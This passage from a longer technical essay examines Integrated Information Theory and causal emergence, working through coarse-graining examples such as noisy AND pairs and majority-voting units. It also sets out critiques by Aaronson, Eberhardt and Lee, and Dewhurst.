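A defender could point to the procedure of Mayner and colleagues, which derives the probabilities for larger units from the matrix of the smallest units by following sequences of small steps and averaging. This gives every coarser description a matrix, even if its behaviour has memory, but that matrix might predict the system's behaviour poorly after a particular history. The procedure also requires a valid matrix for the smallest units, and Barrett and colleagues doubt that physics supplies one. They point out that the most successful fundamental theories, including general relativity and the standard model of particle physics, describe continuous fields in continuous time.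 They think IIT would need to be reformulated in terms of fields to be compatible with these theories. They allow that space and time might be discrete at the smallest scales, but note that IIT does not base its discrete units on any such physics.

Barrett proposed a field-based version of IIT in 2014, and Tononi and Koch (2016) answered a later paper of his in *A reply to Barrett (2016)*. Continuity came up again when Chris Rourk commented on the quantum paper. Rourk proposed that the brain may use a partly quantum, partly classical mechanism, which IIT's framework would not easily capture. In their *Reply to Rourk* (2023), Albantakis, Prentner and Durham take no position on whether the brain works this way. They answer that the theory is committed to discrete units and does not use them only as a simplification, so researchers would have to convert continuous processes into discrete ones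 before applying it. They add that the variables in Rourk's mechanism already seem to be discrete, and that consciousness seems to be a large-scale phenomenon that does not rely on microscopic quantum processes.

Tononi and Boly explain that IIT needs a finite number of units and a smallest unit size, because otherwise its minimums and maximums might not exist. *Only what exists can cause* acknowledges that physics has not settled whether the universe is discrete. Barrett and colleagues' objection about fields therefore stands, because IIT assumes that the universe is discrete.

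Converting a continuous process into a discrete one can also create the alternatives that the 2026 formulas require. Suppose a hand moves an eighth of a turn around a dial at each step. If the description has eight positions, the next position is certain and φ_s is zero. If it has only two, the left and right halves, the hand stays in the same half with probability 0.75 and its φ_s as a copying unit is 0.415 ibits, even though it always spends exactly four steps in each half before crossing over. IIT's rules for larger units would exclude the two-position description if the dial had eight smallest positions, but a continuous dial has no smallest positions for those rules to apply to.

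## Determinism gained or lost by grouping units: causal emergence

Describing the dial by its two halves instead of its eight positions makes an exact process look uncertain. Grouping states can also give a noisy or degenerate system a coarser description in which every state leads to one successor with certainty. If the coarser description scores higher on a measure of causation than the finer one, the system shows causal emergence. The result depends on the grouping and the measure, and EI and IIT's measures often give different results.

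### Building the coarser matrix

One gets a coarser matrix from a finer one in three steps:

1. Sort the fine states into groups. Each group becomes one state of the coarser system.
2. To set the coarser system to a group, put the fine system into each member of the group equally often, and average the resulting rows.
3. To find the probability of arriving in a group, add up the entries for all its members.

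Hoel and *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* then calculate EI by setting every group equally often, however many members it has. Critics object to this choice more than to any other part of the theory.

In the exact AND pair, if 00, 01 and 10 together count as "off" and 11 counts as "on", off always leads to off and on always leads to on. This grouping raises EI from 0.811 bits to 1 bit. The pair has no noise, so the whole gain comes from the fall in degeneracy from 0.594 to 0. Grouping the three pairs in Hoel's cycle of six AND gates raises the cycle's EI from 2.43 to 3 bits.

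### Seven restless states and one that stays put

Hoel's standard example has eight states. Each of the first seven moves to each of those seven with probability 1/7, and the eighth always stays where it is. The average of the rows is uniform, with an entropy of 3 bits. The entropies of the individual rows average 7/8 × log₂ 7 = 2.456 bits, so EI is 0.544 bits (Hoel prints 0.55). State 8 contributes more than two thirds of this, because setting the system to state 8 gives 3 bits of information about the next state, while setting it to any other state rules out one of eight possibilities and gives only 0.19 bits.

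Now suppose states 1 to 7 form one group and state 8 forms the other. Each group always leads to itself, so EI is 1 bit. Grouping lowers the size term, log₂ N, from 3 bits to 1 but raises effectiveness from 0.18 to 1, so their product, EI, is higher than before.

The number of restless states makes no difference to the grouped system. With 1,023 of them and one fixed state, EI is 0.011 bits before grouping and still 1 bit after. The restless states' rows don't have to be identical either. In another of Hoel's matrices, most of the seven restless states have different transition probabilities, and grouping raises EI from 0.81 bits to 1 bit.

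Hoel compares grouping to error correction, because random movement inside a group no longer counts as an error. In the Intrinsic Perspective newsletter essay *I figured out how to engineer emergence*, Hoel traces this to multiple realisability, which means that many fine-grained arrangements can produce the same coarse state, just as many arrangements of particles produce the same temperature.

As with the AND pair treated as a channel, the gain comes from a change in input frequencies. Setting the two groups equally often means setting state 8 half the time and each of the other seven states one fourteenth of the time. With those frequencies, the fine matrix also yields exactly 1 bit. The fine description can therefore carry as much information as the coarse one, and its EI is lower only because EI weights all eight states equally.

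### Dropping the size of the system

EI is effectiveness times log₂ N, so a grouping increases EI only if it raises effectiveness by a larger factor than it lowers log₂ N. Suppose eight states form two blocks of four, and each state moves with equal probability to any state in its own block. EI is 3 − 2 = 1 bit, and it is still 1 bit when each block becomes a single state. Grouping has removed all the noise, but by this measure there is no causal emergence.

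Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, treats cases like this as a failure of EI and compares grains by effectiveness alone. By this measure, grouping raises the block system's score from 0.33 to 1. Hoel also gradually raises the probability that each state stays the same, until all eight states are fixed. As he does so, the advantage of grouping shrinks to zero, because the transition matrix becomes a permutation matrix, which has no errors to correct.

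Jansma and Hoel show that a system's score can depend heavily on how its states are grouped. Their six-state system scores 0.63 at its finest grain, 0.84 when the states are sorted into three groups one way, and 0.13 when they are sorted into three groups another way. The better grouping pairs states whose transitions mostly stay within the pair. The worse one averages dissimilar rows, which makes the coarse transitions more uncertain than the fine ones.

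Both groupings have a lower EI in bits than the finest grain, so a researcher looking for higher EI would reject them. The finest grain has an EI of 0.63 × log₂ 6 = 1.63 bits, compared with 0.84 × log₂ 3 = 1.33 bits for the better grouping and 0.21 bits for the worse.

There are 203 ways to group six states and 4,140 ways to group eight. The 2013 theory used only the grouping with the highest EI. Jansma and Hoel instead keep every grouping that scores higher than all the finer ones beneath it, and credit each with its gain. Their example has one source state, two states in a cycle and two sink states. Of its 52 possible groupings, they keep five, including the ungrouped states. The grouping into source, cycle and sinks contributes the most. In their version, a system can have causal workings at several scales at once.

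### Three units that vote

Engineers use redundancy to remove errors. Suppose three units each compute the majority of all three at every step, and each errs independently with probability 0.1.

At the fine grain, each row has an entropy of 3 × 0.469 = 1.407 bits, so determinism is 0.531. The four states with a majority of 1s share one row, and the four with a majority of 0s share another. The next states therefore cluster at 000 and 111, and degeneracy is 0.244. EI is 0.862 bits, and the normalised score is 0.287.

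We can now describe the three units as one bit whose value is their majority. This bit errs only if at least two units err, which has a probability of 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028. Its EI is 0.816 bits. Voting cuts the error rate from 10% to 2.8%, but EI falls slightly.

The missing 0.047 bits come from merging the next states. Seeing 111 is stronger evidence than seeing 110 that the previous majority was 1, but the majority bit is 1 in both cases. *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* also allows grouping only the present states and keeping the next states separate. Here that would leave EI at 0.862 bits, because the units respond only to the majority.

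The 2025 score almost triples, from 0.287 to 0.816, because the majority bit has a maximum of 1 bit and the three units have a maximum of 3. The two measures thus disagree about whether voting produces causal emergence:

| System | EI, fine (bits) | EI, grouped (bits) | 2025 score, fine | 2025 score, grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact AND pair | 0.811 | 1 | 0.406 | 1 |
| Seven restless states, one fixed | 0.544 | 1 | 0.181 | 1 |
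| Two blocks of four | 1 | 1 | 0.333 | 1 |
| Six states, better grouping | 1.63 | 1.33 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Three voting units | 0.862 | 0.816 | 0.287 | 0.816 |

Under the 2026 IIT formulas, majority voting lowers φ_s. A single copying unit with an error rate of 10% has a φ_s of 0.152 ibits. The majority bit of three such units, treated as a single unit, copies with a reliability of 0.972 and has a φ_s of 0.041 ibits, because redundancy removes most of the alternatives that the errors provided. With five units, the error rate would be 0.9% and φ_s would be 0.012 ibits. The 2023 formulas rank these cases in the opposite order and give the three-unit majority bit 0.93 ibits.

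### What IIT accepts as a larger unit

IIT restricts which groups can count as units. Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic units*, set out the rules in a paper that appeared eleven days after the 2026 revision but still uses the 2023 formulas. A larger unit can combine several smaller units, several time steps or both. A mapping specifies which arrangements of the parts count as on and which as off, and the theory uses the mapping that gives the whole system the highest φ_s. The main restrictions are these:

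- A larger unit has exactly two states. With more states, the mechanisms inside the unit could distinguish between them and raise the score, while cuts between the larger units could not reach those mechanisms.
- The parts must pass the test that the exact ring of five bits failed, with a higher φ_s together than any smaller system among them. They don't have to score higher than systems that contain them or partly overlap with them.
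- Two larger units in the same system cannot share a part, or rely on the same outside unit to carry their influence.

The second restriction prevents researchers from building a unit out of parts that barely interact. Marshall and colleagues give the example of two unconnected units. Each has a φ_s of 0.024 ibits, but the pair has zero, so the pair is not a unit. If a connection changes a unit's probability of turning on by only 0.01, the pair has 0.005 ibits, which is still too little. If the connection changes that probability by 0.25, the pair qualifies.

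The three voting units fail the same test. At least two of them always agree, so if one cuts the connections from the third unit to those two, their majority stays the same whatever the coin flips produce. The cut causes no loss on the effect side, so the triple has a φ_s of zero in all eight states, whichever formulas one uses. A vote is robust because it doesn't need any single voter, and the group is reducible under IIT for the same reason. The majority bit's 0.041 ibits therefore belong to a grouping that would not count as a unit under IIT.

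IIT's exclusion rule also applies across grains. Jansma and Hoel credit several descriptions of the same parts, but under IIT only the one with the highest φ_s counts.

### A pair that sometimes beats its parts

The smallest system that gains from grouping under IIT has two units, A and B, both currently off. Each turns on with probability 0.05 if both are off or if only it is on, 0.06 if only its neighbour is on, and 0.95 if both are on. Each is thus a noisy AND gate with a very slight extra influence from its neighbour.

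Using the 2023 formulas, Marshall and colleagues find that φ_s is zero for each unit alone and 0.005 ibits for the two together, so the pair may form a larger unit. Of the 14 possible mappings, the best one counts the pair as on only if both units are on. The larger unit then stays off with probability 0.997 and stays on with probability 0.90, so it copies its own state fairly reliably. Its φ_s is 0.788 ibits, about 150 times that of the pair treated as two units.

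The parts score low because their influence on each other depends on both being on. When both are off, changing one of them hardly matters, so a cut between them loses little. When they are grouped into one unit, there is no connection between them to cut.

Mayner and colleagues repeated the calculation with the 2026 formulas while varying the base probability p, which was 0.05 in the original, between 0 and 0.5. The pair qualifies as a unit at every value, but the larger unit beats its parts only when p is above 0.096. If p is too low, the larger unit is almost certain to stay off and so has too few alternatives. At 0.05, its effect differentiation is only 0.004 ibits, just below the 0.005 of its parts. (Applying the published formulas to these probabilities gives a lower crossover, at about 0.056, but the larger unit loses at 0.05 on either figure.)

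If the pair counts as on when *at least one* unit is on, it stays off with probability 0.9025 at p = 0.05. Its φ_s under the 2026 formulas is then 0.148 ibits, far more than its parts have. Under the 2023 formulas, the same mapping gives 0.16 ibits, less than the mapping that requires both units to be on. IIT calls for the mapping with the highest φ_s, so the revised formulas seem to make the pair a larger unit at p = 0.05 after all, but with a different definition of "on".

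Another of the paper's examples has the same problem. Its four units form two pairs, and each unit mainly responds to whether both units of the other pair are on. Under the 2023 formulas, each pair has a φ_s of 0.044 ibits and the four units together have 0.020. When each pair is grouped into one unit that is on only if both its parts are on, the two larger units together have 1.004 ibits. But they are so likely to stay off that their effect differentiation is about 0.020 ibits, and under the 2026 formulas their φ_s cannot exceed that. With this mapping, the larger units would have a lower φ_s than the pairs of small ones.

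The revision also allows a single unit to gain from a longer time step. Under the 2026 formulas, a copying unit with a reliability of 0.9 has 0.152 ibits over one step, 0.286 over two and 0.40 over three, if its state over the longer step is its last value. Marshall and colleagues argue that a single unit can never gain in this way, because each additional update adds more noise. That is true of specification, but the noise also adds alternatives that the unit lacked. The longer-lasting unit would still have to pass the test for larger units.

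### Where a larger unit's alternatives come from

Mayner and colleagues identify three sources of differentiation at a coarse grain.

**Inherited chance** comes from the parts. The majority bit errs 2.8% of the time because its voters err 10% of the time.

**Unknown fine detail** is the only reason why the exact ring of five bits, described as one unit, has an uncertain next state.

**Outside fluctuations** matter only over steps longer than one update. Suppose a unit flips when an outside unit, N, is 1 and otherwise keeps its value. N is 1 at random a quarter of the time and is now 0. Over one update, IIT holds N at 0, so the unit's next state is certain. Over two updates, IIT fixes only N's first value, so the unit ends up where it began with probability 0.75.

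Mayner and colleagues conclude that larger units often have more differentiation than their parts. This is not a general rule, because grouping can also average errors away, as it does in the voting units. In most systems grouping will do both, and the balance depends on the mapping. Chip designers group transistors so that uncertainty inside a group has almost no effect on the next coarse state, which makes a well-designed bit a poor choice of larger unit by the 2026 formulas.

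### Does the gain come from the weights?

In *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)* (2017), Aaronson argued that causal emergence is only a matter of normalisation. His example is a deterministic version of Hoel's, in which states 1 to 7 all lead to state 1 and state 8 leads to itself. EI is again 0.54 bits, this time because of degeneracy, and grouping the first seven states again raises it to 1 bit.

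Setting the eight fine states equally often, however, puts the system in the seven-state group 7/8 of the time. If the coarse matrix keeps these weights, instead of weighting the two groups equally, it also has 0.54 bits, and the gain disappears. In general, when the weights match, the fine state gives at least as much information about the future as the group does, because the fine state determines the group. This is the data processing inequality.

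Aaronson accepts that higher-level causes exist. A person scratches their nose because it itches, and no physicist would give a better explanation in terms of particles. But he thinks reductionists have always accepted this, and that the mathematics of causal emergence gives them no reason to change their minds.

Hoel's 2017 version of *When the map is better than the territory* already responds to the charge that an experimenter imposes the coarse weights. It argues that interventions only reveal a causal structure that is already there, and that nature sometimes supplies inputs with a similar distribution. Aaronson replies that nature could supply many other distributions too. Hoel sent a five-page response, which Aaronson read, but he stood by the objection. Hoel later attributed the criticism to a misunderstanding of the theory in *a primer on causal emergence*, published in The Intrinsic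 Perspective.

Hoel makes a better case for separate weights in a 2025 paper. If coarse weights had to follow from fine ones, testing a light switch would mean weighting its two positions by how many atoms are involved in each. Nobody does this, and the argument justifies equal weights for an experimenter who can only flip the switch. But it doesn't show that the switch has causal power that its atoms lack. The eight-state example suggests that the switch has no such extra power, because the fine matrix also yields 1 bit under the same interventions.

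Hoel also answers that causal emergence does not depend on EI or on one choice of weights. *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) tests a dozen measures from different fields and finds emergence with all of them, under many assumptions. EI is the most conservative of the dozen. In 2025, Hoel added an example in which the coarse weights follow from the fine ones, as Aaronson demands, and the coarse description still scores higher.

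The eight-state system shows how this is possible. With weights of 7/8 and 1/8, the two groups have a determinism of 1 and a degeneracy of 0.456, so their 2025 score is 0.544. The fine matrix scores 0.181. Both matrices have 0.544 bits of information, but the score divides this by the maximum, which is 1 bit for two states and 3 bits for eight. Grouping the voting units also raises their score, even though their information falls. This requires no change of weights, because equal weights for the eight fine states already give equal weights to the two majorities.

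The 2025 version therefore meets Aaronson's objection about weights, but by measuring a different quantity, how much of its own state space a description uses effectively. This is a reasonable thing to want from a model, and a coarse model can be better at it, but that is weaker support for the claim that causation is stronger at the coarse grain.

### Ambiguous interventions

In *Causal Emergence* (2022), Eberhardt and Lee object to the coarse interventions themselves. Setting the system to a group means averaging over the group's members, so one coarse intervention can stand for several different actions with different results. They also object that marginalisation (leaving a variable out of a model) and abstraction (grouping its states) do not commute, so the order of the two steps changes the answer. They attribute both problems to the averaging steps and to the uniform distribution,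 which is not part of the system under study.

The noisy AND pair illustrates both problems when we count it as on if at least one unit is on. Setting it to "on" can mean turning on one unit, after which the pair is off at the next step with probability 0.893, or turning on both, after which that probability is 0.0025. The coarse matrix gives 0.596, which matches neither case.

Grouping the states first and then applying the coarse matrix twice gives a 22% probability that the pair will be on two steps later, whatever its state at the step in between. Applying the fine matrix twice and then grouping the states gives 37%.

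The objection does not apply to every grouping. The majority bit has an error rate of 0.028 whichever arrangement of its voters one sets, and the seven restless states in Hoel's standard example all behave identically. In the 2025 version, Hoel checks whether each coarse description is consistent with the fine dynamics and discards those that are not, which removes the worst cases. But a consistent description can still give no information about the system, as when all states are merged into one.

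IIT's rules for larger units test how well the parts hold together, but they don't check whether the members of a group behave alike. The mapping that gives the AND pair the highest score under the 2026 formulas is ambiguous, and its ambiguity is part of the reason for the score, because the formulas count unknown fine detail as a source of alternatives. Eberhardt and Lee regard such ambiguity as a defect in a causal model, while Mayner and colleagues hold that it contributes to the unit's existence. Defending the latter position requires holding that the arrangement inside a unit makes no difference from the unit's own perspective, even though it largely determines what the unit does next.

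### Is it causal, and is it emergent?

Dewhurst (2020), in *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, accepts the calculations but questions the name "causal emergence". EI measures how reliably interventions bring about particular outcomes. Dewhurst argues that this supports claims about good causal explanations but not about new causal powers, which are what most philosophers who write about emergence are interested in.

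Dewhurst argues that comparing grains would be a problem even if EI did measure causal power, because nobody can change a coarse state without also changing the fine states that make it up. An intervention on the majority bit is always an intervention on the voters, so any effect it has is also an effect of intervening on the voters. If causal power were greater at the coarse grain, there should be a matching change at the fine grain. There is none, so only the description has changed.

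Dewhurst concludes that the emergence is epistemic, meaning that it concerns what people can predict and explain. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, Dewhurst treats the coarse structure as a "real pattern", a regularity that allows a more efficient description than a list of every fine detail. Whether such a pattern exists is still an objective fact about the system, and EI could be a way to find it. But someone who could track every fine state would not need the pattern.

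Hoel agrees that the coarse states can be reduced to the fine ones, but denies that their gains in determinism and specificity can be. In one of Hoel's examples, a thermostat shows 20°C. The exact positions of the particles in the room would be enough to predict the reading, but the temperature is necessary for it and the exact positions are not, because many other arrangements would produce the same reading. Similarly, a signal to a neuron cannot determine exactly which ions will cross its membrane, but it can determine that the neuron will fire.

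The examples show that the temperature is the better answer to the question "What caused the reading?", and Dewhurst would accept this too. They do not settle whether a better answer implies a stronger cause. Hoel's later position is closer to Dewhurst's than his earlier one. The 2013 theory let a coarse description with higher EI replace the fine one, which Hoel now finds counterintuitive. In the 2025 version, the fine grain keeps its own contribution and the coarser grains add to it.

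Hoel also concedes that causal emergence would vanish if the fine description had no uncertainty and no shared effects, as in a permutation matrix. If all noise in scientific models came from ignorance, only a model of the whole universe could remove it. Hoel answers that nobody could intervene on such a model from outside, so it would contain no causes in the interventionist sense.

An epistemic reading is not enough for IIT, because the theory's choice of grain is supposed to determine what exists and what is conscious. Dewhurst does not discuss consciousness, but notes that the version of causal emergence based on integrated information also depends on coarse-graining, which means that much of the criticism applies to it too.

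Recent work on emergence in general makes that position harder to hold. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) defines emergence as the improvement of a chosen property under a chosen grouping, so the same system can show emergence for one property but not for another. Picking the grouping with the highest value makes the result depend less on the observer, but only for that property and the same set of allowed groupings. More than one grouping may also tie for the highest value.

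In IIT, the property that matters is φ_s, which is derived from the theory's proposed essential features of experience. But the definition of φ_s has changed, and at p = 0.05 the change alters which arrangements of the AND pair count as "on", although both units behave exactly as before.
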